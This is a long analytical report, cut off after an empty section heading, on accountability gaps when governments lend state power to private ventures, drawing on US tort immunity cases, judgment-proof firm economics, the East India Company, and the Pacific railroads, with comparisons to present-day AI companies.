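# Accountability gaps when governments lend state power to private technology ventures

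## How governments lend power to private ventures, and how responsibility can be lost

Governments often want something built that they do not want to build themselves. Instead of setting up a public agency, they give a private company some of what states have and companies lack, and let the company run the project. In this report, lent state power means land, money, credit, exclusive rights, powers of compulsion, immunity or legal protection that a government gives to a venture it does not own. English monarchs lent power to trading companies, and the United States has lent it to railroads, to the nuclear power industry and, since 2025, to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). These forms of power differ considerably in how much they cost the public and how visible that cost is.

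- Land: in 1862 Congress granted public land along the route to the companies building the first transcontinental railroad.
- Money: under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the US government gives grants to companies that build chip factories in the country.
- Credit: in 1979 Congress agreed to guarantee up to $1.5 billion in loans to the carmaker Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy.
- Exclusive rights: Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the East India Company a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope.
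- Compulsion: a company with a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline can force landowners along the route to sell it a right of way.
- Immunity and legal protection: since 1957 a federal law has limited what the operator of a nuclear plant can owe after an accident.

Lending state power differs from ownership, because an owner appoints the managers, takes the profits and has no one else to blame when something goes wrong. Some people want government ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the top American AI firms, and the think tank R Street, which opposes the idea, considers President Trump an ally of it. The essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* goes further and argues for turning the two companies into government agencies. Ordinary regulation restricts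 what everyone in an industry may do, whereas lending expands what a particular venture can do. In an ordinary purchase, the government pays the going price and the seller gets nothing else. A purchase becomes more like lending when the government also supplies the factory or promises to cover the seller's liability, and the line between the two is not sharp.

"Soft nationalization" is a newer term with two meanings. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, uses it to mean that a government gains control over a company without taking ownership, through reporting duties, early access to products, security rules and priority claims on output. The essay argues that this is already under way in the United States. An executive order of June 2026, for example, set up a voluntary 30-day route for AI companies to show federal officials a new model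 before release. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, which is closer to part-ownership. The first meaning is more useful here because it describes control without ownership.

Soft nationalization gives the state power over a company, whereas lending lets a company use the state's power. The two often occur together, because a company that needs public help with chips, electricity and permits is in a weak position to refuse officials who want access. But a government may also lend a great deal without asking for control, or gain a say over what a company releases without accepting any of the liability.

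### Three questions

When a government lends power to a venture, it helps to ask who pays if the venture causes harm, who has a duty to monitor it, and who can stop it. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no party with the means to pay, the duty to monitor or the power to stop the venture can be held responsible. A gap can be partial. Victims may be compensated even though nobody was monitoring the venture, or an agency may have monitored it closely without the authority to intervene.

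It is often unclear who can stop a venture. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, after reports that users could get around its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it. The restriction stopped the product this time, but if nobody clearly holds that power, it is hard to say who would be at fault if nobody acted the next time.

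### Suing the government

A government that approved a private venture, and often helped to finance it, can pay almost any judgment over the harm the venture causes. But under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) explains that for most of US history, Americans injured by federal employees could in practice get compensation only by persuading Congress to pass a private bill naming them. The Congress that sat from 1927 to 1929 received 2,268 private claim bills asking for more than $100 million. It passed 336 of them, worth about $2.8 million, and only 144 of those were for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence.

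The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 replaced much of this. It lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence roughly as they could sue a private employer, and Contino and Kuersten put the payments for fiscal year 2022 at about $525 million. The Act covers federal employees but not contractors, so a private company's carelessness does not become the government's merely because the government helped the company. (Contractors may have a defense of their own when they did what the government directed.) A victim therefore has to show that officials were negligent in making or supervising the arrangement. The Act's discretionary function exception can block such a claim, because it preserves the government's immunity for officials' policy choices, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused."

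To apply the exception, courts ask whether the official had a choice to make, and then whether it was the kind of choice that depends on public policy. If both are true, the suit fails, even if the decision was careless. The rule is defensible because Congress did not want judges to second-guess policy through damages suits, or officials to govern while worrying about being sued.

The 1947 disaster at Texas City, Texas, shows how broadly the U.S. government can be protected from liability. That April, two ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertilizer blew up in the harbor, leveling much of the city and killing many people. The fertilizer came from government plants that private firms ran for the Army, to the Army's specifications. About 300 claims totaling $200 million depended on a test case, *Dalehite v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1953. The trial judge had found officials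 negligent in how they had the fertilizer made, packed, labeled and shipped. The Court assumed these findings were correct but still ruled for the government, because officials had made the decisions at the planning level, considering cost and output. For example, bagging the fertilizer at a lower temperature would have slowed production or made it much more expensive. The Court also held that the government is not liable simply for engaging in an unusually dangerous activity, although victims can often sue a private firm on that ground.

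The same exception protects officials who oversee private companies. In 1973, a fire that started in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 killed 124 of the 135 people on board. Victims' families argued that federal officials had certified the design even though its towel bin broke the government's fire rules. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in 1984, in the *Varig Airlines* case. With fewer than 400 engineers for this work, the Federal Aviation Administration spot-checked what manufacturers submitted and lent some of its power to manufacturers' employees by appointing them as inspectors. The justices treated spot-checking as a policy choice about how to use a small staff. The ruling did not shield Boeing, so the accountability gap was not complete, but it means that an agency can be responsible for overseeing an industry while victims have no way to enforce that responsibility.

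The exception does not apply when the law leaves officials no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), which Contino and Kuersten discuss alongside cases the government won, the parents of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed its maker without first receiving test data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. The wording of a supervisory duty therefore matters a lot. A rule that officials "must receive the data before licensing" exposes the government to suit, while one that they "may inspect" mostly doesn't, and a few mandatory words in otherwise optional guidance are not enough. The Court left the exception in place in its most recent major case on it, about FBI agents who raided the wrong house near Atlanta. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025), the justices unanimously let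 the family continue their suit on other grounds and told the lower court to consider whether the exception applied. Justice Sotomayor, joined only by Justice Jackson, suggested reading the exception more narrowly.

### When the venture cannot pay

Victims can usually sue the venture itself, but it may not have enough money to compensate them. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, so it has too little reason to prevent that harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident will treat it like a $30,000 accident, because they can't lose more than they have.

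Suppose a firm has assets A and may cause harm L with probability p. The expected harm is p × L, but the firm's expected liability is p × min(L, A), because it can't pay more than it has. If A = $10 billion, L = $100 billion and p = 1%, the expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, and the firm's expected liability is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. The firm bears a tenth of the expected harm, and the remaining $900 million falls on the victims or on whoever compensates them.

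This distorts two decisions. The first is whether to go ahead. If the venture is worth $400 million to its owners, they will proceed, because the firm expects to bear only $100 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. The second is how careful to be. An $80 million safety program that halved the probability of the accident would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the firm only $50 million, so the firm would skip it.

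That second result assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts would regard the $80 million program as proper care, buying it removes the whole $100 million of expected liability, so the firm buys it. Shavell proves more generally that firms somewhat short of assets have a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability, though a firm with very few assets will be careless under either rule. But a negligence rule does not deter ventures that are not worth their risk even when everyone is careful.

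Public support can change a firm's expected liability in several ways, one of which is a legal cap. A firm with $200 billion could pay for the accident in full, so it faces the whole $1 billion of expected liability. If the law caps its liability at $10 billion, its expected liability falls to $100 million, and it has the same incentives as the poorer firm. Dari Mattiacci (2003) counts legal caps alongside limited assets as sources of judgment-proofness.

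The effect of a guarantee depends on whom it protects. If the government promises victims whatever the $10 billion firm cannot pay, victims are fully compensated, but taxpayers take on the expected $900 million and the firm's incentive to prevent accidents stays as weak as before. If the government instead covers everything above the first $1 billion so that the firm survives, the firm's expected liability drops to $10 million. Loan guarantees weaken lenders' incentive to guard against accidents. If $8 billion of the firm's $10 billion is borrowed, lenders who expect to lose it all in an accident will charge about $80 million for that risk, and some will insist on precautions. If the government guarantees the loans, lenders do neither, and the owners' expected loss is 1% of their own $2 billion, or $20 million.

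A government can guarantee a private venture without signing anything. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to refuse help to disaster victims. A firm that counts on a rescue therefore has a guarantee it doesn't pay for.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes combining it with limited liability for AI developers, as in the nuclear industry, because insurers with their own money at stake will monitor and price the risk. But in Shavell's model, a firm that must insure fully takes the right amount of care if insurers can observe its precautions, and no care if they can't. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that any one company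 can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. For the firm in the example, a fairly priced policy of that size would cost $200 million and bring its expected costs to $300 million, still less than a third of the expected harm.

How much this matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is open to dispute. Trout expected judgment-proofness to be the main problem but concluded that it was not. The largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion judgment, and the model leaves out the future profits and non-monetary losses that bankruptcy would mean for a firm's owners. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That seems right as far as it goes, and it is a reason to count expected future profits as part of A. But the $20 billion figure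 is based on what insurers can cover, not on what an AI disaster might cost, and many more companies would be unable to pay a judgment of $100 billion or more.

### Why governments lend anyway

A venture can be worth having even if no firm could pay for its worst accident. If the venture in the example brought the public $5 billion in benefits, they would outweigh its $1 billion of expected harm, but a rule that only firms with $100 billion may try would probably prevent it. Shavell makes the same objection to minimum-asset rules, citing a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000. Private investors also ignore benefits they cannot sell, such as national defense or knowledge that others will use, so they will turn down some risks that the public has good reason to take. Nuclear power is the standard case. Insurers and plant operators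 made it clear that the industry was not viable without a government backstop, and Trout argues that once they had one, they committed more of their own money than they otherwise would have.

The other argument is speed. When the Army wanted fertilizer for occupied Germany, Japan and Korea in 1946, it turned to private firms because they had the staff and the production experience. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about China, where the state could take over an AI company but might lose the best researchers and slow the work. The claim is plausible but hard to test, since governments seldom build the same thing both with and without private firms.

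Both arguments are stronger if the government charges for the risk it takes on, but its record of doing so is poor. Trout notes that the US flood insurance program has struggled to set adequate prices, and that the terrorism and nuclear programs have charged essentially flat rates regardless of each policyholder's risk. There is some evidence that the terrorism program made insurers less careful than their counterparts in other rich countries. The government eventually phased out its promise to cover nuclear operators' losses, partly out of concern that it made them less careful, and had the plants insure one another instead.

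## The East India Company and the British state, 1600 to 1858

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I chartered a company of merchants to trade with Asia. The Crown put up no money. According to British History Online's summary of the charter, the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants were to send out ships at their own expense, and for fifteen years no other English subject could trade in the East Indies without their licence. Anyone who broke the monopoly would forfeit ship and cargo, half to the Queen and half to the Company, and stay in prison until he gave a £1,000 bond not to try again. The merchants also paid no customs duties on their first four voyages. Unlike the public land that Congress later gave to railroads, a monopoly costs a government almost nothing to grant, but customers and excluded rivals pay for it afterwards.

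The Queen could end the charter on two years' notice if it did not prove profitable to the crown and the realm, and she promised to renew it for another fifteen years if it did. Because the test was profit to England, the Company could behave badly in Asia without risking its charter.

Accounts differ on whether the Company's original charter let it wage war. The historian William Dalrymple, in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026), writes that the charter authorized it to wage war and run colonies. But according to the commentary on an extract of the 1600 text, *Charter of the East India Company*, the English merchants lacked the explicit powers of war and diplomacy that their Dutch rivals had. In 1661, Charles II added the right to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. The Crown therefore lent military power to a company that was already sixty years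 old and had shareholders to satisfy.

### From trade to taxation

The Company's army defeated the nawab, or governor, of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and won again at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the defeated Mughal emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Parliament had never decided that a trading company should govern some 30 million people. The nawab kept formal charge of civil administration, so the Company had the revenue without the duties of government. Within a few years it had raised land revenue by about 30 percent. Parliament's main response, in 1767, was to demand £400,000 a year for the Treasury, which gave ministers a reason to want the taxes to continue.

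Then the harvests failed in the autumn of 1768 and the summer of 1769, and smallpox spread. Rice prices doubled by the end of 1769 and tripled again in 1770. The Environment & Society Portal puts the deaths at as many as ten million, a third of the population. Dalrymple estimates perhaps a fifth. The historian Rajat Datta argues for about 1.2 million, and the demographer Tim Dyson considers ten million barely credible, because nobody had counted the population and many farmers who vanished from their villages had moved elsewhere.

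Writers also disagree about how much the Company was to blame for the famine. In the spring of 1770 its council in Calcutta raised the land tax by 10 percent to meet its revenue targets. It bought 120,000 maunds of rice (roughly 4,000 tonnes) for its army, and some of its employees and their Indian agents cornered the local grain supply. Relief in Calcutta and Burdwan reached about 3,000 people a day. But the Company did order officials to prevent grain monopolies, with little success, and it raised the tax on the advice of Muhammad Reza Khan, the Indian official who ran Bengal's finances for it. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, argues that political explanations of Indian famines overstate the role of the state, which often lacked the knowledge to act, but that argument is mainly about the nineteenth century. Bandopadhyay (2023), in *The Bengal Famine of 1770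 and State Formation in Two Spaces*, describes how the Company and the British elite blamed the famine on the corruption of Indian society.

It seems that drought caused the shortage and the Company made it deadlier, though nobody can now work out by how much. Even a precise figure would not have helped the victims, who had no vote in London and no court that would hear a claim against the Company for a famine. The nawab had no army with which to resist it.

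The famine did eventually hurt shareholders. The Company's stock fell, and in June 1772 Alexander Fordyce, a Scottish banker who had speculated heavily in it, disappeared, leaving debts of £550,000. His bank failed, others followed, and by the autumn the directors were asking for a bailout. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773. Dalrymple attributes the rescue to the stock's importance to public credit and to its ownership by, on his count, about 40 percent of the House of Commons. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives a lower figure in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), saying that nearly a quarter of members in the 1770s held the stock or drew the Company's pay. By either estimate, many of the members voting on the rescue stood to gain from it.

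The Company repaid the loan within a few years, so the taxpayer's direct loss was small, but the indirect damage was larger. To help the Company sell its surplus tea, Parliament let it ship directly to America and undercut the merchants there, and in December 1773 men in Boston threw the tea into the harbor. Britain and the colonists had been quarrelling over taxes since the 1760s, so Dalrymple oversimplifies when he writes that this lost Britain thirteen colonies. The episode is still a good example of a government making a private company's problem its own.

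### What Parliament could control

Parliament attached conditions to the rescue. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta with judges from England, and barred the most senior officials from taking gifts or trading on their own account. It also made the directors show ministers their correspondence about revenue, government and war, but gave ministers no power to overrule the Company. In Calcutta, Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, had one vote in five, and three hostile councillors outvoted him for two years. The Supreme Court heard complaints against the Company's tax collectors until 1781, when Parliament removed revenue disputes and the council's official acts from its jurisdiction. People in Bengal could then no longer go to the court about taxation, the subject on which the Company could hurt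 them most.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave ministers the power they had lacked by creating a Board of Control. The Board, made up of privy councillors, could read and rewrite the Company's dispatches on government, war and revenue, and send secret orders to India. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. Parliament also declared in the Act that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes. But letters took months to arrive, and Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large territories anyway. By 1803 the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British Army.

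The Board also proved easy to influence, even when it had all the authority it needed. *British Acts of State in English Courts* (Perreau-Saussine, 2008) describes how the Board handled the debts of the Nabob of Arcot, a ruler in southern India who had borrowed heavily from Company employees and others at up to 25 percent interest. In 1784, almost as soon as Parliament had decided to investigate these debts, the Board accepted those from before 1777 in full, without an inquiry, and set aside tax revenue from the region to pay them. The creditors included several directors of the Company and fourteen members of Parliament, and they had supported Pitt's side in that year's election. How much the Board gave away is unclear, but when the creditors later claimed another £30 million, only a twentieth of that proved valid.

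Edmund Burke, the member of Parliament who attacked that decision, also led the prosecution of Hastings. The Commons impeached Hastings for misconduct in India. His trial opened before the House of Lords in February 1788, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795. His defense cost him about £70,000, which may have frightened later governors, but the Company then gave him a pension of £4,000 a year. Impeachment also reaches only one person at a time. A conviction would have punished Hastings without reducing the Company's powers or compensating anyone in Bengal.

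The strongest control on the Company was the expiry date of its privileges. For a long time governments used renewal to raise cash. In 1744, for instance, the Company lent the state £1 million and got an extension. By the nineteenth century Parliament was using renewal to take powers away. In 1813 it ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India, so that the Company kept a monopoly only on tea and trade with China, and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories. In 1833 it abolished the remaining monopoly and made the Company stop trading, leaving a shareholder-owned body whose only business was governing India.

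Renewal worked as a check because Parliament did not have to prove that the Company had done anything wrong, as it did in an impeachment. The Company's privileges lapsed unless Parliament renewed them, so the Company had to ask. But the opportunity came only every twenty years, and the pressure in 1813 came largely from British merchants who wanted a share of the trade, not from concern for Indians. In 1833 Parliament also gave the shareholders generous terms, guaranteeing them a dividend of 10.5 percent, or £630,000 a year, and charging it to Indian taxpayers.

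Parliament ended the Company's rule in India only after the uprising of 1857 and the British campaign to suppress it, which together killed hundreds of thousands of people. In 1858 it transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. The Act charged the Company's debts and dividend to the revenues of India alone, so the people the Company had harmed had to pay them. Dalrymple counts 85 years between the first parliamentary intervention and the last, and treats the outcome as proof that states can master corporations. They can, but in this case the state took control only after most of the harm was done.

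### What the courts would hear

Courts had to decide whether the Company was a business, which anyone could sue, or a government with sovereign immunity. The first important answer came in a suit over the Nabob of Arcot's debts. In 1781 the Nabob had handed his tax revenues to the Company, which agreed to account for them and set them against what he owed. He later sued for that account, in practice on behalf of his private creditors. The Company replied that its agreements with him were treaties between sovereigns, so no English court could hear the case. In 1791 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Thurlow, rejected this defence and said he considered it absurd to plead that no court anywhere had jurisdiction.

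Two years later, in *Nabob of the Carnatic v East India Company*, other judges dismissed the suit. They held that the treaty was political and not commercial, and treated the Company as though it were an independent neighboring state, although it was a corporation that existed by permission of Parliament. The government's law officers argued the Company's side. They said the court should not examine the dispute partly because the Board of Control, which Parliament had created to make the Company answerable, could now send secret orders to India. The Company might therefore be unable to reveal its reasons for keeping the money.

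The clearest loser was Kamachee Boye Sahaba, the eldest widow of the Raja of Tanjore. When the Raja died without a male heir in 1855, the Company took over his state and emptied the palace, seizing the family's jewels, clothes and cows, and the children's carriages. A judge in Madras held that the Company had authority to take only state property, so the widow could sue for the rest. In 1859 the Privy Council, the empire's final court of appeal, overturned that ruling. Lord Kingsdown found no legal justification for the seizure, and concluded from this that it was an act of state, which courts could not examine. As Perreau-Saussine puts it, the Crown had successfully delegated to the Company a power to act illegally.

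This left the Company better off when it offered no legal pretext. In another case, *Forester v Secretary of State*, the Company had taken back lands from the estate of the Begum Sumroo, along with her arms and military stores, on the ground that her right to the land had ended with her death. Because the Company claimed to be acting under the law, the Privy Council was willing to review whether its actions were lawful, and the claimant won compensation for the arms.

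The 1858 Act let people sue the Secretary of State for India whenever they could previously have sued the Company, so the old limits on suing the Company carried over. In 1861 the Peninsular and Oriental Steam Navigation Company (P&O) sued because workers at a government dockyard in Calcutta had negligently injured one of its horses. Chief Justice Barnes Peacock held the government liable because a private firm could also run a dockyard. But he added that nobody could sue over acts done under powers that only a sovereign, or someone it had authorized, could lawfully use.

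Applied strictly, this rule left ordinary people without a remedy in quite minor disputes. In Calcutta High Court's *Nobin Chunder Dey vs The Secretary Of State For India* (1875), a shopkeeper had won five licences to sell liquor and drugs at a government auction and paid the deposit. Officials then refused to give him the licence papers, and he had to close his shops. The judges dismissed his whole claim, including the claim for his deposit, without deciding whether he was right, because only a government can levy excise duty. The judges in Madras High Court's *The Secretary Of State For India In ... vs Hari Bhanji* (1882) thought this went too far. They would have limited the immunity to acts such as war and treaties, which do not claim to rest on ordinary law, and let courts hear disputes over taxes. The salt merchants in that case won the right to sue but lost on the merits. The stricter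 reading survived into the 1960s, when India's Supreme Court relied on the P&O distinction to deny compensation to a merchant whose gold the police had seized and a constable had stolen.

Under the American rule in *Varig Airlines*, victims could not sue the regulator but could sue Boeing. In India the immunity covered the private company itself. A shipping line could recover damages for its horse, but the Raja's widow depended on the government's goodwill to get anything back.

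### The British South Africa Company

Britain continued to charter companies after 1858. In 1889 it chartered the British South Africa Company, which the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes had set up to take control of land north of the Transvaal. The company could make treaties, keep a police force and govern, under loose supervision from London, and Britain would get a colony without paying for it.

On 29 December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, the British South Africa Company's administrator, led about 500 men, most of them company police, into the Transvaal, then an independent Boer republic. He meant to support a rising by foreign workers in Johannesburg, but the rising failed and Boer forces captured the raiders within days. Cecil Rhodes, who ran the company, was also prime minister of the neighboring Cape Colony, which made him the person best placed to stop it. The British government had not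 ordered the raid, though historians still argue about how much Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, knew in advance.

Britain still had to deal with the consequences. The Transvaal demanded compensation from the British government, including £1 million for "moral or intellectual" damage. In March 1896, while much of the company's police force was out of the country, the Ndebele rose against the company's rule, and British troops helped put the rising down. The raid also worsened relations with the Boers, and Britain went to war with them in 1899. Rhodes resigned both posts, and a London court sent Jameson to prison for a short time. The company went on governing until the 1920s, with a Crown officer now in command of its police.

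### Are AI companies like the East India Company?

Several writers have compared technology companies with the East India Company since 2025, but they don't all mean the same thing. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) presents the tech giants as instruments of state power, with the chipmaker Nvidia serving American policy under President Trump. Dalrymple worries about nearly the reverse, that companies are capturing the state. Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarizes a 2025 essay by the political scientist Allison Stanger, who uses the phrase "AI Raj" and compares the Company's gradual takeover of India with the rapid entry of DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, into American government. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) adds that AI companies are taking over public functions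 while the people who use their systems have "no exit and no voice".

The East India Company is not a literal precedent for AI companies, which cannot levy taxes, run courts or raise an army and have no legal monopoly. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, argues that technology companies may lack the Company's economic and military power but arguably have greater cultural and political influence worldwide, though such influence is hard to measure. The essay's claim that the Company once controlled half of global trade also looks inflated beside Dalrymple's narrower figure of three-quarters of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s.

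Stanger's claim about exit is also too strong. A farmer in Bengal could not choose another tax collector, but someone who dislikes one AI model can use a competitor's. Stanger does show that users who switch lose the history they have built up with one company's system. That is a real problem, but it is much more like changing banks than living under the Company.

The US government has also shown that it can act quickly against an AI company. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic to allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic has sued. Dalrymple compares this with 1773 but notes that Parliament was trying to restrain a company's violence, whereas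 the Trump administration was trying to remove restraints that a company had put on itself. So officials who have the power to stop a company will not necessarily use it to prevent harm.

The comparison is more persuasive about dependence. In 2022 Musk declined to enable Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relied on, near Russian-occupied Crimea, and reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Armed forces that come to rely on a company's AI models would face the same problem. Political spending is a looser parallel. The biggest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single congressional primary in New York. But Mukunda notes that the winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Voters can also push back in a way that Bengalis could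 not. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion.

AI companies also differ from the East India Company in that they have no charter for Congress to decline to renew. Parliament's best tool for controlling the Company was the expiry date attached to its monopoly. Stanger proposes a similar limit for AI systems run by libraries and other local institutions. Each system would have a charter that ends after a few years unless the community's board votes to continue it. That could work well for a county archive, but it would be much harder to impose on a company that has already raised and spent hundreds of billions of dollars. The settlement of 1833 suggests that the company's shareholders would expect somebody to buy them out.

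## The Pacific railroads and their land grants

In July 1862, during the Civil War, Congress chartered the Union Pacific Railroad Company to build a line west from the Missouri River. It also authorized the Central Pacific, an existing California company, to build east and meet it. Union Pacific's charter had no expiry date, unlike the East India Company's privileges, but Congress kept the right to amend or repeal it at any time. Congress was slow to use that right except for its own benefit.

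### The bargain

*An Act To aid in the construction of a railroad* (1862) gave the railroad companies a 400-foot-wide strip through public land, with free stone and timber from the land beside it. For every mile of track, they also got ten one-square-mile sections, five on each side. The companies got the odd-numbered sections and the government kept the even-numbered ones, in a checkerboard pattern. According to Wyoming Almanac's *Building the Rails*, some members of Congress had wanted to give away a solid strip, but critics feared that this would let the railroads block settlement. Congress also promised to extinguish Native Americans' title to the land "as rapidly as may be".

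The government lent the companies 30-year Treasury bonds paying 6 percent interest, which they could sell to investors. The loan was $16,000 a mile on the plains, $32,000 a mile between the Rockies and the Sierra Nevada, and $48,000 a mile for 300 miles of mountains. Commissioners chosen by the president inspected each finished stretch before the companies received anything for it. The government could take the whole line if the companies had not finished it by July 1876.

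By 1864 investors had subscribed to only about $2 million of the Union Pacific's $100 million in stock, and in July of that year Congress made the terms much more generous.

| Term | 1862 | 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Land per mile of track | 6,400 acres | 12,800 acres |
| Coal and iron land | Excluded with other mineral land | Included |
| Government's mortgage on the railroad | First in line | Behind an equal amount of the company's own bonds |
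| Bonds held back until the whole line was finished | 15 to 25 percent | None |
| Government freight bills kept to repay the loan | All | Half |
| Directors appointed by the president | 2 | 5 |

Each mile of flat Nebraska track that the Union Pacific finished in 1866 brought the company up to 12,800 acres, worth $16,000 at $1.25 an acre, the price at which Congress meant settlers to buy leftover railroad land. The company also received $16,000 in government bonds for each mile and could issue another $16,000 in its own bonds by mortgaging that mile. At the average prices the Union Pacific got for its bonds, the two issues raised about $29,900. The builders spent about $31,600 on an average mile there, so borrowed money covered roughly 95 percent of the cost before the company sold any land.

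The government gave the land outright and lent the money on easy terms. The Treasury paid the bondholders their interest every six months, and the Supreme Court later held that the company did not have to repay most of it until the bonds matured. The company also owed no interest on these payments. Over thirty years, a $16,000 debt at 6 percent simple interest grows to $44,800, compared with about $94,000 if the interest is compounded every six months.

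The government lent $27.2 million to the Union Pacific and $27.9 million to the Central Pacific and a company it absorbed. The Union Pacific's land grant was 11.3 million acres, which brought in a little under $2 an acre if the company's estimate for the land still unsold in 1886 is right. The grants to all the Pacific lines and their branches totaled 26 million acres, slightly more than the area of Ohio.

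### Whom the conditions protected

Congress protected the government's own interests fairly well. The companies had to repay the bonds, put 5 percent of their net earnings toward the debt each year once the line was finished, and give federal mail, troops and supplies priority. They could not charge the government more than private customers paid, a cap that writers often wrongly describe as a special low rate.

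Shippers got much less protection. Congress could cut unreasonable fares, but only once the line's net earnings passed 10 percent of its cost, which gave the company a reason to report a high cost. The 1864 law let anyone whose telegram the company refused to send sue for $100 plus damages, but farmers shipping wheat had no such right.

Congress promised settlers that they could buy any granted land the Union Pacific had not "sold or disposed of" within three years of finishing the line, at no more than $1.25 an acre. The promise turned out to be nearly worthless because the company had mortgaged its land to raise money, and in *Platt v. Union Pacific* the Supreme Court held that a mortgage counted as disposing of it. Owners of private land along the route could get compensation, set at what the land would have been worth without a railroad, but the company could move in while they appealed.

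Neither law included protections for workers. The president's commissioners had to check the culverts and confirm that the rails were American-made, but they were not required to check on working conditions. The Central Pacific relied on more than 10,000 Chinese laborers, who tunneled through the Sierra Nevada with black powder and nitroglycerin. Estimates of the number who died range from about 50 to more than 1,000, because the company kept no count.

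### Crédit Mobilier

In the 1860s nobody knew whether the finished railroad would make money. Building it was a safer way to profit, since the bonds arrived as each stretch was finished. In 1864 Thomas Durant, the Union Pacific's vice president, bought the charter of an obscure Pennsylvania finance company, which he and his partners renamed Crédit Mobilier of America. The Union Pacific's shareholders then became shareholders in it too, so the same people owned both the railroad and the company that built it.

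The Union Pacific's board awarded construction contracts at high prices to friendly individuals, who passed them to Crédit Mobilier or, later, to seven trustees acting for its shareholders. The contractors built the track for much less and shared the difference. On the first 247 miles, the railroad paid about $52,500 a mile for work that cost about $31,600. The law also required buyers to pay cash for Union Pacific stock, so the railroad wrote the contractors a check, which they immediately returned in exchange for shares.

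Estimates of the total profit vary widely, mostly because the railroad paid partly in its own bonds and stock, which were worth far less than their face value. Crédit Mobilier's bookkeepers put it at $42.8 million, counting the bonds and stock at face value, and a House committee in 1873 put the cash value at $23.4 million. Notes on a Stanford University website for the historian Richard White's book *Railroaded* give $11.9 million, and the economic historian Robert Fogel arrived at $13 million to $16.5 million. Even the lowest estimate is about three times the $3.75 million that Crédit Mobilier's shareholders had invested.

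Five government directors sat on Union Pacific's board during this time. They could not own the company's stock, at least one of them had to sit on every committee, and they were supposed to inspect the line and answer questions from the secretary of the interior. But the shareholders elected the other fifteen directors, who could outvote them on any contract, and the board also set the government directors' pay. The commissioners who released the bonds did not check costs either, because their job was only to confirm that the track existed.

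The ban on government directors owning stock also covered the Union Pacific but not Crédit Mobilier. James Brooks, a New York congressman and government director, got fifty Crédit Mobilier shares at face value, when they were worth far more, and had them put in his son-in-law's name. Another congressman, Oakes Ames of Massachusetts, who held the largest construction contract, sold shares on similar terms to members of Congress, writing that he was placing them "where they will do most good to us". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873) concluded that Ames wanted to head off harmful legislation, especially any regulation of the Union Pacific's rates. It also found that most of the buyers had not understood his purpose, which is hard to believe of all of them. The House censured Ames and Brooks, and nobody went to prison.

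In 1864 the House rejected a stronger check. John Pruyn, a New York congressman who owned Union Pacific stock, had proposed that the treasury secretary and the attorney general approve every construction contract before the company received any bonds. His rule would have let the two officials stop the fraud, though they might not have done so. In 1962 Congress again tried presidentially appointed directors, on the board of the satellite company Comsat.

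### Why the government lost in court

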